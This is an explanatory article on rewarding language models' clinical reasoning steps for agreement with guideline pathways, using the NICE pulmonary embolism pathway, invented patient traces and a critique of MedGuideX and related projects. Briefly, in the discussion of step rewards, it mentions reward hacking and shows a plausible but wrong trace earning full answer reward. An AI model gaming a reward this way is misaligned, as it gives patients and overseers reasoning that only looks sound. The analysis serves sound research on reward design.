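# Rewarding clinical reasoning steps for agreement with a guideline pathway, and how plausible but wrong steps earn reward

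## What it means to reward a reasoning step against a clinical pathway

Rewarding reasoning steps against a clinical pathway is a way to train language models to work through medical cases. The model writes out its reasoning one step at a time, and a scoring procedure compares each step with what a clinical practice guideline recommends for that patient. Such a guideline is a published set of recommendations on how to diagnose or treat a condition. Steps that agree with the guideline earn a higher numerical reward, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write steps like them.

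In reinforcement learning, the model under training is the *policy*. For each case the policy writes a *trace*, which is a sequence of reasoning *steps* leading to an answer. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. An *answer reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, typically 1 for a match with the recorded answer and 0 for anything else. A *process reward* gives each step its own number. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field, a trace for problem $p$ is $\tau = (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n)$ and the reward for step $i$ is

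$$r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i).$$

A step's score depends on the case, the steps before it and the step itself. A six-step trace gets six scores instead of one, so a low fourth score points to the fourth step.

### Why score the steps at all

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For example, a model asked which scan a breathless patient needs might overlook her recent operation, add up her risk score wrongly and still name the right scan, because her true score was so far above the cut-off that the mistake made no difference. Training then reinforces the mistake along with the answer. When the next patient's score is close to the cut-off, the same mistake leads to the wrong scan.

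Scoring reasoning steps took shape in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues distinguished final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the written reasoning. Their results suggested that feedback on answers alone is enough, and needs fewer labels, when only the final answer matters. Feedback on the process, or an approximation of it, helped achieve low trace error. They generally favoured answer feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

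Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 by having human annotators grade every step of mathematical solutions. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward large reasoning models*, report that this significantly improved accuracy, but that human labelling on this scale is too expensive to sustain. The gain also seems to depend on how the scores are used. Liu and colleagues find that step scores are often better than whole-answer scores for choosing among finished solutions. They find a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where reward hacking (raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure) can be severe.

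By Uesato's rule, medicine seems suited to process feedback, because few clinical answers can be tested quickly and completely. But a medical step is harder to grade than a mathematical one, because whether it is right can depend on the patient. "Half of 48 is 24" is true in every problem, while "a negative blood test rules out a clot" is a safe conclusion for some patients and a dangerous one for others. Grading a medical step also takes knowledge from outside the trace. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, argue that a model's parameters may not hold all the medical knowledge needed, and that a step scorer should be given guidelines and similar documents. Guidelines can also change, unlike the rules of arithmetic.

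### Guidelines, trees and paths

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main producer of clinical guidelines in England, expects professionals to take its recommendations fully into account. But it also states that "it is not mandatory to apply the recommendations", and clinicians remain responsible for deciding what suits the individual. A doctor who departs from a guideline for a good reason has not made an error, but a training reward for agreement with the guideline will score the departure lower unless its designers provide for such cases.

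Many recommendations have the form "if this condition holds, do that". Chained together, they form a decision tree, in which each branching point checks a fact about the patient and each branch leads to an action or another check. The *reference path* is the sequence of conditions and actions that the guideline prescribes for a given patient; some papers call it a decision flow. A *pathway reward* is any reward that measures how well a trace agrees with one or more reference paths.

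### The example: suspected pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism (PE) is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually a clot that has travelled from a deep vein in the leg. It can kill quickly, and its symptoms resemble those of many milder conditions. The usual scan, a computed tomography pulmonary angiogram (CTPA), involves radiation and an injected contrast dye, so doctors spend much of the investigation working out who needs it.

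The tree comes from NICE's *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2020), guideline NG158, which covers adults who are not pregnant. NICE last updated the recommendations in August 2023 and last reviewed it on 1 May 2026. The clinician begins with a history, an examination and a chest X-ray to look for other causes. If suspicion of PE is low and another diagnosis is feasible, the PERC rule, a short checklist, can help the clinician decide whether further tests are necessary. If the clinician does suspect PE, the next step is the two-level Wells score.

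| Clinical feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms of deep vein thrombosis (at least leg swelling and pain on pressing the deep veins) | 3 |
| An alternative diagnosis is less likely than PE | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 beats per minute | 1.5 |
| An operation within the past 4 weeks, or immobilisation lasting over 3 days | 1.5 |
| Previous deep vein thrombosis or PE | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
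| Cancer (on treatment, treated in the last 6 months, or palliative) | 1 |

The total decides the branch:

- **More than 4 points, PE likely.** Offer CTPA immediately if possible. If the scan has to wait, offer anticoagulant treatment in the meantime.
- **4 points or fewer, PE unlikely.** Offer a D-dimer test, which measures a fragment that clots release as they break down, with the result within 4 hours if possible. After a positive result, go on to CTPA. After a negative one, stop any interim anticoagulant, think about other diagnoses and tell the patient that PE is not likely.

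Kidney function comes in at the scan. For a patient with severe renal impairment, an allergy to contrast or a high risk from irradiation, NICE recommends assessing whether a ventilation/perfusion scan would be a suitable alternative to CTPA. "Severe" means an estimated creatinine clearance below 30 ml/min, and the flowchart version of the tree, NICE's *Venous thromboembolism*, specifies the Cockcroft and Gault formula for it:

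$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg} \times k}{\text{serum creatinine in µmol/L}}$$

with $k$ = 1.04 for women and 1.23 for men.

Laboratories report the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) more often than creatinine clearance, and a separate flowchart from NICE (2024) on iodine-based contrast does use eGFR. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical woman of 86 who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine of 100 µmol/L would have a creatinine clearance of about 25 ml/min, while the standard eGFR equations would put her near 45. A trace with the step "eGFR 45, above 30, so kidney function is no obstacle to CTPA" would look competent but compare the wrong number with the threshold.

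The kidney branch also shows how a guideline can change. According to NICE's *Update information* (2020), the 2020 revision added the definition of "severe" to make clear that not every degree of renal impairment excludes CTPA. A scorer built on the older wording could have rewarded a step that sent a patient with mild impairment to the alternative scan. In August 2022 NICE corrected an error in the flowchart itself, so any program that faithfully reproduced the earlier flowchart would have included the error.

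Guidelines also differ between countries. According to *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* (de Wit, 2026), the 2026 American guideline on acute PE holds that a low D-dimer effectively excludes PE at low *or intermediate* clinical probability. For the usual type of assay, the threshold is the patient's age times 10 μg/L. Endovascular Today's *AHA/ACC Issue First Acute PE Guidelines With New Clinical Classification System* puts the boundary for going straight to imaging at a probability of 50%. NICE classes a patient with a Wells score of 5 as "likely" to have PE, but an American clinician might reasonably call her intermediate and start with the D-dimer. The invented patient below has a score well clear of the boundary, which avoids this dispute.

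### Two invented traces

A 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain. She had a hip replacement 16 days ago and a deep vein thrombosis six years ago. Her heart rate is 112. Her legs look normal, her chest X-ray is clear, and she has no cancer, no contrast allergy and no blood in her sputum. Her creatinine is 80 µmol/L. Staff have already ordered a D-dimer test, which came back at 410 µg/L. The patient and both traces are invented.

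*Invented trace, sound:*

1. Sudden breathlessness and chest pain, with no other cause on examination or X-ray, raise the suspicion of PE.
2. Wells score: PE more likely than the alternatives (3), heart rate above 100 (1.5), recent surgery (1.5), previous thrombosis (1.5). Total 7.5.
3. A total above 4 makes PE likely and calls for immediate CTPA. The D-dimer result does not change that.
4. Creatinine clearance is about 75 ml/min and she has no contrast allergy, so CTPA is suitable.
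5. Answer: CTPA now, with interim anticoagulation if the scan has to wait.

*Invented trace, wrong branch:*

1. Sudden breathlessness and chest pain, with no other cause on examination or X-ray, raise the suspicion of PE.
2. Wells score: 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7.5, so it is important to exclude PE.
3. Her D-dimer is 410 μg/L. The age-adjusted threshold at 58 is 580 μg/L, so the result is negative.
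4. A negative D-dimer excludes PE without the need for imaging.
5. Answer: no PE. Consider muscular pain or an early chest infection.

Almost everything in the wrong-branch trace is accurate, including the sum and the threshold. Step 4 is a rule that clinicians apply every day to patients with 4 points or fewer, and it is wrong here only because this woman has 7.5. A *plausible but wrong step* like this one reads as competent clinical reasoning but is false for the patient or does not follow.

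The branch matters because the same negative D-dimer result leaves much more risk when an embolism was likely before the test. We can illustrate this with assumed round figures, in which the D-dimer is positive in 95% of people with an embolism and negative in 40% of people without one. Among 1,000 patients of whom 10% have PE, the test is negative in 5 of the 100 with an embolism and 360 of the 900 without, so about 1.4% of those with a negative result have a missed embolism. If 60% have PE instead, the test is negative in 30 of the 600 with an embolism and 160 of the 400 without, and the share with a missed embolism is nearly 16%, more than ten times as high.

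The answer reward would usually miss this mistake if the training question were "Does this patient have PE?" and the recorded answer came from the scan she eventually had. By the same figures, about 84% of high-risk patients with a negative D-dimer turn out to have no embolism. The wrong-branch trace would therefore earn full reward in roughly five cases out of six, and training would strengthen the habit of skipping the scan. The answer reward would catch the mistake if the question were "What is the next investigation?", so whether answers alone are enough depends a good deal on the question asked.

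### Three ways to score a step

A step scorer should give step 4 of the wrong-branch trace a low score. Researchers have built such scorers in three different ways.

One option is to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which takes in the case and the steps so far and returns a number for the latest step. Yun and colleagues built a medical PRM that also takes in retrieved documents, including guidelines. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest score for the whole trace, so one bad step is enough to give the trace a low score. Their training labels came from an *LLM judge*, a language model that they prompted, rather than specially trained, to grade steps. A PRM can handle free text and cases that nobody anticipated. Whether it marks down step 4 depends on what it learned from its labels. The sentence in that step is true in most of the places where a model would have seen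 it, but false here because of a number two steps earlier. Liu and colleagues point out that some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely it is to lead to the right final answer. With "no PE" as the recorded answer, a PRM of the second kind could rate step 4 highly and be working as designed.

A *rule check* is a fixed program that needs no trained model. It might, for instance, read the Wells items, add them up, compare the total with 4 and test whether the next action belongs to the matching branch. Step 4 fails every time, for a reason anyone can inspect. The hard part is getting the facts into the program. Three of this patient's 7.5 points come from the item "an alternative diagnosis is less likely than PE", which is a clinician's judgement rather than a measurement. The program can check the addition but not that judgement. Without those three points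 she has 4.5 and stays on the same branch. If she also had no earlier thrombosis, the judgement would decide the branch, because she would have 6 points with it and 3 without.

The remaining approach is to match the trace against reference paths. Her own path has four elements: suspected PE, Wells above 4, no obstacle to contrast, and CTPA. The wrong-branch trace contains the first two, so a simple count of overlaps gives it half the credit, even though it sends a high-risk patient home without a scan. The trace also matches three of the four elements on the path for a low-scoring patient: suspected PE, Wells of 4 or fewer, negative D-dimer, and consider other diagnoses. If the matcher searches the whole guideline for the best fit without first fixing which branch the patient is on, the trace scores higher on that path than on her own. But requiring a single path is too strict, because several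 valid paths can support the same decision (*path multiplicity*). For example, if her leg had been swollen, NICE would have let the clinician start with the investigations for leg thrombosis instead.

People often use "process reward model" (PRM) loosely for all three approaches. Liu and colleagues define a reward model as a function with learned parameters, separate from rule-based checkers. This stricter definition is worth keeping because the approaches fail for different reasons. A trained PRM can give a high score to fluent nonsense that resembles its training data. A program that adds up Wells points doesn't have this problem, but it will keep applying an outdated threshold until someone updates it.

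## Turning a guideline into paths that can be checked

A scorer can compare a trace with a reference path only if a program can read that path. Guidelines are written as prose, tables and flowcharts, and people have been trying to turn them into programs for decades. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), which compares language models with fixed rules at carrying out guidelines, lists among the early attempts the Arden Syntax and PROforma, two formal languages for clinical rules that run on structured patient data. The main obstacle was the labour involved. According to *Using Large Language Models to Retrieve Critical Data from Clinical Processes* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2024), experts at the Mayo Clinic need up to two weeks to write a short care pathway and up to seven months to write a complex one.

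A language model can draft such a pathway in minutes, so it is now feasible to build thousands of them, though clinicians may never read most of them.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 841 American guideline documents into 2,793 small Python functions and trained a model on questions generated from them. Their evidence is clinical rather than mathematical, but it is mainly final-answer accuracy on benchmarks, plus one small study with physicians.

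### From document to function

Shen and colleagues began with a collection of 37,970 documents based on the training corpus of Meditron, a 2023 medical language model. They kept only American sources, because recommendations differ between countries. A language model then labelled each document with its disease or drug, its target population and its date. Where labels matched, the team kept the newest document. The model also discarded incomplete documents. Of the 841 that remained, 607 came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 234 from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature.

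The team cut these documents into 3,127 chunks, and a language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from them. For each one, the model recorded the population, the condition, the action, any exceptions and, where available, the grade of evidence. The team dropped 827 candidates that had no concrete condition and action, and 127 near-duplicates, which left 3,796.

Each of these became a decision tree. A language model acting as validator checked whether the tree was complete, whether its conditions were clear, whether every branch ended in an output and whether the guideline supported the variables. About a quarter of the trees failed, leaving 2,800. Only seven more failed at the next stage, which compiled each tree into Python and checked whether the code ran on sampled inputs and matched the tree.

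The function below is an invented example in the same style, based on the NICE recommendations for pulmonary embolism.

```python
def next_step(wells, d_dimer_positive, clearance,
              contrast_allergy, radiation_risk):
    if wells <= 4:
        if not d_dimer_positive:
            return "consider other diagnoses"
    if clearance < 30 or contrast_allergy or radiation_risk:
        return "consider a ventilation/perfusion scan"
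    return "CTPA"
```

In the notation of Shen and colleagues, $X$ is the list of the patient's variables and $Y = f(X)$ is the guideline's output. Each condition in the tree is a predicate $a_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i(X)]$, which equals 1 if the condition $g_i$ holds for this patient and 0 if it doesn't. Running the function activates a sequence of predicates that together select the output, and this sequence is the path:

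$$\pi_f(X) = (a_{i_1}, a_{i_2}, \ldots, a_{i_k}).$$

The 58-year-old woman with a recent hip replacement has a Wells score of 7.5 and no obstacle to CTPA, so her path has four entries: Wells of 4 or fewer (no), clearance below 30 (no), contrast allergy (no), high radiation risk (no). The output is CTPA. Each entry must include its yes or no value, because a patient with 3 points is checked against the same first condition but takes the other branch.

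Her path does not include the D-dimer, because the program never reaches that line. A checker that had this path could therefore flag the invented wrong-branch trace, which cleared her because of a negative D-dimer. It would need no medical judgement to do this, but it would still have to recognise the D-dimer step in free text.

### Sampling patients and changing one finding

Once they had a function, Shen and colleagues could sample any number of artificial patients and run the code to get the correct output for each. They required that the sample cover all the decision conditions in a tree and that "no diagnosis" outputs not dominate. This produced 4,963 *factual* questions. A language model also wrote a reasoning trace for each one by putting the executed path into words.

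Covering every condition is a weaker requirement than covering every branch. A tree with even one condition has at least two branches, so covering every branch of 2,793 functions would take at least 5,586 questions. The factual set is smaller, so it leaves out some branches. Given the balancing rule, many of the missing branches are probably those where the right decision is to do nothing.

A second set of 5,028 *counterfactual* questions asks how the decision would change if one finding were different. The model is given the original decision and the patient's variables, with one or more hidden. It has to infer the hidden values from the decision, change the named finding while holding everything else fixed, and predict the new decision. The team kept only cases in which the change altered the decision.

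Suppose a patient has a Wells score of 3, a creatinine clearance of 75, no allergy and no special radiation risk. Her D-dimer result is hidden, and the recorded decision was CTPA. The model is asked what the decision would have been with a clearance of 25. A patient with a score this low reaches CTPA only after a positive D-dimer, so the hidden result must be positive. With a clearance of 25, the function returns the ventilation/perfusion scan. A model that wrongly inferred a negative result would answer "consider other diagnoses".

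The reward for these questions multiplies three checks, each worth 1 or 0:

$$r_{\mathrm{CF}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{X}_{\mathrm{hid}} = X^{\star}_{\mathrm{hid}}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(X_{\mathrm{obs}}, x_{\mathrm{int}}, \hat{X}_{\mathrm{hid}}) = Y_{\mathrm{obs}}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_{\mathrm{cf}} = Y^{\star}_{\mathrm{cf}}].$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the original value of the finding that changes, hats mark the model's statements, and stars mark the true values. The model must name the intended hidden value, running the function with that value must reproduce the original decision, and the new decision must be correct.

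The second check is redundant as written. The true hidden value always reproduces the original decision, so any response that passes the first check also passes the second. The first check can also be too strict. If the same question is asked about a patient with a Wells score of 7.5, her D-dimer could be positive or negative, because it plays no part in the decision. A model that answers correctly but guesses the other value earns no reward. The description of the pipeline includes no step that removes such questions.

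### What the training rewarded and what it achieved

Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the policy (Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters) learned to imitate written example traces for a balanced mix of factual and counterfactual questions. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several traces for the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This stage used only factual questions, with 24 traces for each. A response in the wrong format scored −1. Any other response earned an answer reward based on comparing its answer with the function's output, which was treated as correct.

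MedGuideX supplies reference paths but does not use a pathway reward, so the final model was never rewarded for following them. Shen and colleagues call $\pi_f(X)$ the unit of guideline logic they want the model to internalise, but the model encountered it only in the example traces. The three-part counterfactual reward was used only in side experiments.

The team tested the model on four benchmarks that were not used to build the functions. MedQA has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. MedCaseReasoning has 897 published case reports. The other two, MIMIC-CDM-FI and ER-Reason, each contributed 1,000 hospital cases. An LLM judge graded the answers on every benchmark except MedQA.

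| Accuracy, % | MedCaseReasoning | MedQA | MIMIC-CDM-FI | ER-Reason | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no further training | 32.66 | 73.21 | 81.60 | 25.70 | 53.29 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge's guideline score | 37.68 | 75.73 | 83.40 | 27.80 | 56.15 |
| MedGuideX-9B | 41.36 | 80.13 | 85.20 | 28.70 | 58.77 |

(The last row actually averages 58.85. The published average fits an ER-Reason score of 28.4, which a percentage elsewhere in the paper also implies.)

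Giving the untrained model relevant guideline passages to read raised its average only to 54.12. Further training on raw guideline text lowered it to 48.45. Exposure to guidelines evidently isn't enough, and most of the improvement came from the generated questions.

The middle row of the table is the paper's closest equivalent to a pathway reward. For each response, the system retrieved the most relevant validated recommendation, using an identifier when one was available and overlapping words otherwise. An LLM judge then decided whether the reasoning was consistent with that recommendation. The reward was the sum of a format score, the answer reward and the judge's score.

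Shen and colleagues take the 2.6-point gap as a sign that executable functions supervise a model more precisely than a judge does, but the details in their appendix make this hard to accept. Both runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, used GRPO on factual guideline questions, and rewarded a correct final answer. In both, the correct answers came from executing the functions. As described, the main difference is that the weaker run added a judge's score to its reward, which seems to have made the results worse.

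Even so, this is not a clean test of step rewards against answer rewards, because neither run used a step reward. The judge gave each response one overall score, based on a single recommendation that might have been the wrong one for the patient. Because the terms were added together, a response with a wrong answer could still gain reward from reasoning that the judge liked. A reward for each step, checked against the executed path, might do better or worse than either run, but the study did not test one.

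The team chose its training recipe by comparing scores on MedCaseReasoning and MedQA, and chose the saved checkpoint by validation scores on the same two benchmarks. MedGuideX beats the judge-based run by 3.7 and 4.4 points on those benchmarks, but by 1.8 and 0.9 points on the two that played no part in those choices. A lead of 0.9 points is nine cases in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

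An *ablation* compared the training recipes. The mix of factual and counterfactual questions did best among the runs with SFT alone, while factual questions did best among those with reinforcement learning alone. The strongest combination was mixed SFT followed by factual reinforcement learning, which gained 8.7 points on MedCaseReasoning and 6.9 on MedQA over the base model. Shen and colleagues suggest that factual questions are closer to the benchmark questions. The ambiguous hidden values may also have hurt the counterfactual runs. Since the questions and the reward changed together, the ablation can't show that checking intermediate values is a bad idea.

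### The physician study

Shen and colleagues asked two practising physicians to compare reasoning traces from MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5.0, because accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. They used 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning in which both models had reached the correct diagnosis. Each physician judged 20 cases, including ten that both judged, which gave 40 judgements on each quality. The physicians saw the correct diagnosis but did not know which model had written which trace.

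| Quality | MedGuideX preferred | GPT-5.0 preferred | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Validity of the reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The headline "win rates" leave out ties. The 85% for faithfulness is 17 of the 20 judgements in which the physicians saw a difference, and in another 20 they saw none. The paper gives no figure for how well the two physicians agreed on their shared cases.

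The bigger problem is that the study compares MedGuideX with GPT-5.0, a different model with a different style. In the three cases that the paper prints in full, GPT-5.0's reasoning is a few sentences long, while MedGuideX writes a long paragraph. That alone could explain much of MedGuideX's lead in completeness. A comparison with the base model or the judge-based run would have shown more about the effect of guideline training. The study also left out every case in which either model was wrong, and the preferred trace may still contain errors.

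One of the printed cases contains such an error. A woman has blurred vision in one eye, and the case notes describe a few inflammatory cells in the anterior vitreous (the front part of the gel that fills the eye) but no inflammation in the anterior chamber (the space in front of the lens). MedGuideX's trace puts the cells in the anterior chamber and then uses the mildness of that inflammation as evidence. Its diagnosis, central serous chorioretinopathy, is correct, so a reward based only on the final answer would give the trace full marks.

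### Other collections of trees

MedGuideX was not the first project to build trees from guidelines. *MEDDM* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) extracted flowcharts from about 5,000 medical textbooks, guidelines and consensus documents. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models follow cancer guidelines, which researchers have since also used for training. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn guidelines into trees and then walk through them one question at a time. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) focused on long documents whose decisions span many pages. These projects differ considerably in how much of the result a person looked at.

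| Project | Material | Human checking reported |
|---|---|---|
| MedDM, Li and colleagues | 1,202 trees from flowcharts | Graduate students compared text, boxes and arrows with the original in two rounds, then looked for structural faults |
| MedGUIDE, Li and colleagues | 55 cancer trees | Manual review of the paths; six annotators rated 500 of 16,000 questions |
| CPGPrompt, Deng and colleagues | Guidelines on headache, low back pain and prostate cancer | Manual validation of every tree; three clinicians reviewed 10 patient descriptions per guideline |
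| Guideline2Graph, Kilic and colleagues | One prostate cancer guideline | Reviewers built a reference graph by hand and scored the output against it |
| MedGuideX, Shen and colleagues | 2,793 functions | None for the recommendations, trees or functions |

The students who checked MedDM had to check that the program had copied each flowchart correctly, but it wasn't their job to judge whether the flowchart was good medicine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may contain errors and outdated knowledge. Li and colleagues also had to deal with loops, such as "treat, reassess, and treat again if necessary". A tree can't contain a loop, so their program cut the link back and put a copy of the repeated box at the end of the branch. The path therefore stops where the original flowchart returns to an earlier decision.

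MedGUIDE avoided the problem by leaving out trees with loops or ambiguous endings. Its 55 trees come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres, and cover 17 cancers. GPT-4o listed every route from the root of each tree to an end point, and people reviewed the list. Several language models then wrote a patient description for each route, leaving out the last step, and the question asked for that step. The answer choices were all the end points of the same tree.

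This produced 16,000 questions. Six annotators rated 500 of them for clinical quality, and a model trained on those ratings scored the rest. Four LLM judges rated the writing. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained. Li and colleagues call the annotators medical experts, but their appendix lists one third-year medical student and five students or researchers in biology and public health.

This process produces questions of uneven quality. In one of the two sample questions in the paper, the patient description includes a plan for six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The question asks for the appropriate consolidation therapy, and the correct option is "Arsenic trioxide consolidation". The other asks whether to consider whole lung irradiation, and the answer is to consider it. A model could get both right without knowing the guideline. Even so, the best of the 25 models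 tested, GPT-4.1, answered only 64% of the questions correctly.

CPGPrompt shows that a system can reach the right decision without identifying the right path. Deng and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Their system scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on whether to refer a patient to a specialist. It scored lower on which pathway the patient belonged to, with 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.47 for headache. The referral scores are less impressive than they look because nearly all the invented patients needed a referral. A program that referred everybody would have scored about 0.97 for prostate cancer, 1.00 for back pain and 0.87 for headache.

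Shen and colleagues also report that CPGPrompt averaged 40.20 on their four benchmarks, well below the untrained model. But they had Qwen3.5-9B write a new tree for every question, so the result is weak evidence of how CPGPrompt would perform with trees that a person has validated.

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* describes a system that turns NICE's diagnostic guidelines into logical rules for a solver instead of Python code. A language model still has to extract the facts from the patient description, so if it misread a finding, the solver would reason correctly from incorrect facts about the patient.

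### How errors get into the reference paths

Guideline2Graph gives the best idea of how often automatic extraction fails, because Kilic and colleagues compared their system's output with a hand-made reference. The reference graph for the prostate guideline had 56 links between decisions, and the system found 49 of them (87.5%). It produced 71 links in total, 22 of which the reference did not support. The better of the two earlier tools they tested found 9 of the 56.

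In a pathway reward, a missing link takes credit away from a sound trace, while an invented link can give credit to a wrong one. Errors also add up along a path, so if links were missing at random, a path of four links would be intact only about 59% of the time. Yu and colleagues report higher figures, with 92% of links correct across 19 Mayo Clinic pathways, but their model received the pathways already encoded as graphs and only had to reproduce them.

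We don't know the corresponding figure for MedGuideX, since a language model did the checking. The model rejected a quarter of the trees, so the check had some effect. But a complete, clear tree can still be wrong. Suppose a tree sends patients with a Wells score of 4 *or more* to CTPA, when the NICE threshold is *more than* 4. Every branch ends in an output, the guideline supports the variable, and the compiled function matches the tree. A patient who coughs up blood and has no likelier diagnosis scores exactly 4, so the function sends her for the wrong test. The example trace, the recorded answer and the reward would all contain the same mistake, so nothing in training would reveal it.

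Deng and colleagues found errors of this sort when they reviewed their trees by hand. The model sometimes miscounted how many features were necessary for rules such as "at least two of these three features". It also grouped loosely related checks and handled conditions about time, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks, less precisely than other findings. They corrected the errors they found by changing the prompt and regenerating the tree, which is practical with three guidelines but much less so with 841.

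MedGuideX can lose a guideline's exceptions because it makes a separate function from each recommendation. It uses at most four chunks per document and two recommendations per chunk, so it extracts no more than eight recommendations from any guideline. The extractor looks for exceptions, but an exception may be elsewhere in the document. If "PE likely, offer CTPA" becomes one function and the advice on severe renal impairment becomes another, the first will return CTPA even for a patient with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a more careful system, which merges neighbouring parts of the guideline and keeps different thresholds separate. When it finds an exception, it instructs the language model to rewrite the affected rules. This should help if the model detects the exception.

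Guideline criteria can be vague, but a function needs a definite yes or no even for matters of judgement, such as the Wells item on alternative diagnoses. MedGuideX discards recommendations that it can't express as a condition and an action, so those it keeps probably over-represent the parts of medicine that are easiest to compute. Its sampled patients also have no missing values. MedDM is closer to a real consultation in this respect, because the model can answer "unable to determine" and ask the patient another question. Deng and colleagues found that subjective assessments remained difficult even with validated trees.

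Keeping only the newest of the documents that share the same labels removes superseded editions only if every edition is labeled the same way. If the language model labels one edition "pulmonary embolism" and the next "venous thromboembolism", both stay. The newest edition in the collection may also be out of date. A collection based on a 2023 corpus would lack the 2026 American guideline on pulmonary embolism unless someone had added it. Cancer guidelines are probably the hardest to keep current. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes how new trials, changes to drug labels and biomarker-specific treatments force increasingly frequent revisions.

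Restricting the collection to American sources removes disagreements between countries, but American organisations can still disagree with each other. The near-duplicate filter doesn't remove these conflicts, because it only removes recommendations whose populations, conditions and actions are all similar. Two recommendations that give opposite advice for the same patient have different actions, so both become functions. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* mentions recent work on programs that resolve such conflicts, but MedGuideX has no such step. If a collection held both the NICE and the American approach to PE, a patient with a Wells score of 5 could have two reference paths, and the function that generated the question would determine which path earned the reward.

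## Training a model to judge each step

A program can execute a reference path, but the trace it has to check is free text, and a policy can word the same step in many ways. A process reward model (PRM) learns to judge that text from examples, usually many thousands of steps already labeled right or wrong. Researchers have mostly tested medical PRMs by having them pick one of several finished answers to exam-style questions. These tests show how well a PRM chooses answers, but they give much less evidence of how well it would work as a training reward.

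### From labels to a score

Training starts with cutting each trace into steps. For Med-PRM, Yun and colleagues told the policy to begin every step with "Step" and a number, and placed a special marker between steps. They threw out traces with fewer than three or more than nine steps.

Each step $s_i$ then needs a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong. At the end of the step the PRM predicts either a plus sign or a minus sign, and the probability of the plus sign is the step's score $r_i$. Training adjusts the model to make the *cross-entropy* over all $K$ steps as small as possible:

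$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\right].$$

Only one of the two terms counts for each step. If the label is 0 and the model gives the step 0.9, the loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. If it gives 0.2, the loss is about 0.22. The loss is therefore largest for confident mistakes. A mistake here means any disagreement with the label, so a PRM trained on bad labels will learn to reproduce them.

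Steps that follow an error are hard to label. In the invented wrong-branch trace, step 4 misapplies the D-dimer rule and step 5 concludes that the patient has no PE. Step 5 follows from step 4 but is false. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a convention that avoids this problem by using the position of the first wrong step as the label. Yun and colleagues told their human graders to give 0 to any later step that relies on a critical error.

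### Combining the scores

To rank whole traces, we have to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM scores two four-step traces about the woman with the recent hip replacement. One takes the wrong branch at step 3. The other is sound but awkwardly worded, so the PRM gives every step a middling score. The scores are invented.

| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Product | Mean |
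|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Sound | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Only the minimum ranks the sound trace higher. The last score doesn't reflect the error at all, because "no PE" follows naturally from step 3. The mean dilutes the error. The product comes close to ranking the traces correctly, but it shrinks with every extra step, so a fifth step at 0.70 would lower the sound trace's score to 0.17. With the minimum, though, a single misjudged step can give a good trace a low score.

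Yun and colleagues use the minimum, as do Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) in *MedS3*, which describes a medical PRM that learned from rollouts. The minimum did worse on clinical notes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, tried nine ways of combining scores and checked how often each one picked the note that physicians preferred out of three. The product managed 56.2%, the mean 55.0%, the last score 51.2% and the minimum 45.0%. There were only 80 cases, so the product beat the minimum by nine notes. The team had also picked this version of the model because it did well on the same cases when its scores were multiplied. Still, it makes sense that the minimum would suit notes less well than reasoning, because a single false step can ruin an argument but a clumsy sentence doesn't ruin a note.

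### Labels from clinicians

Clinicians are well placed to judge each step because they can see when a generally true rule doesn't apply to a particular patient, but labeling steps takes them a lot of work. Yun and colleagues needed a physician and two senior medical students to label 180 steps, while their training data covered more than 11,000 questions, with up to 16 traces for each. They used the clinicians' labels only as a check.

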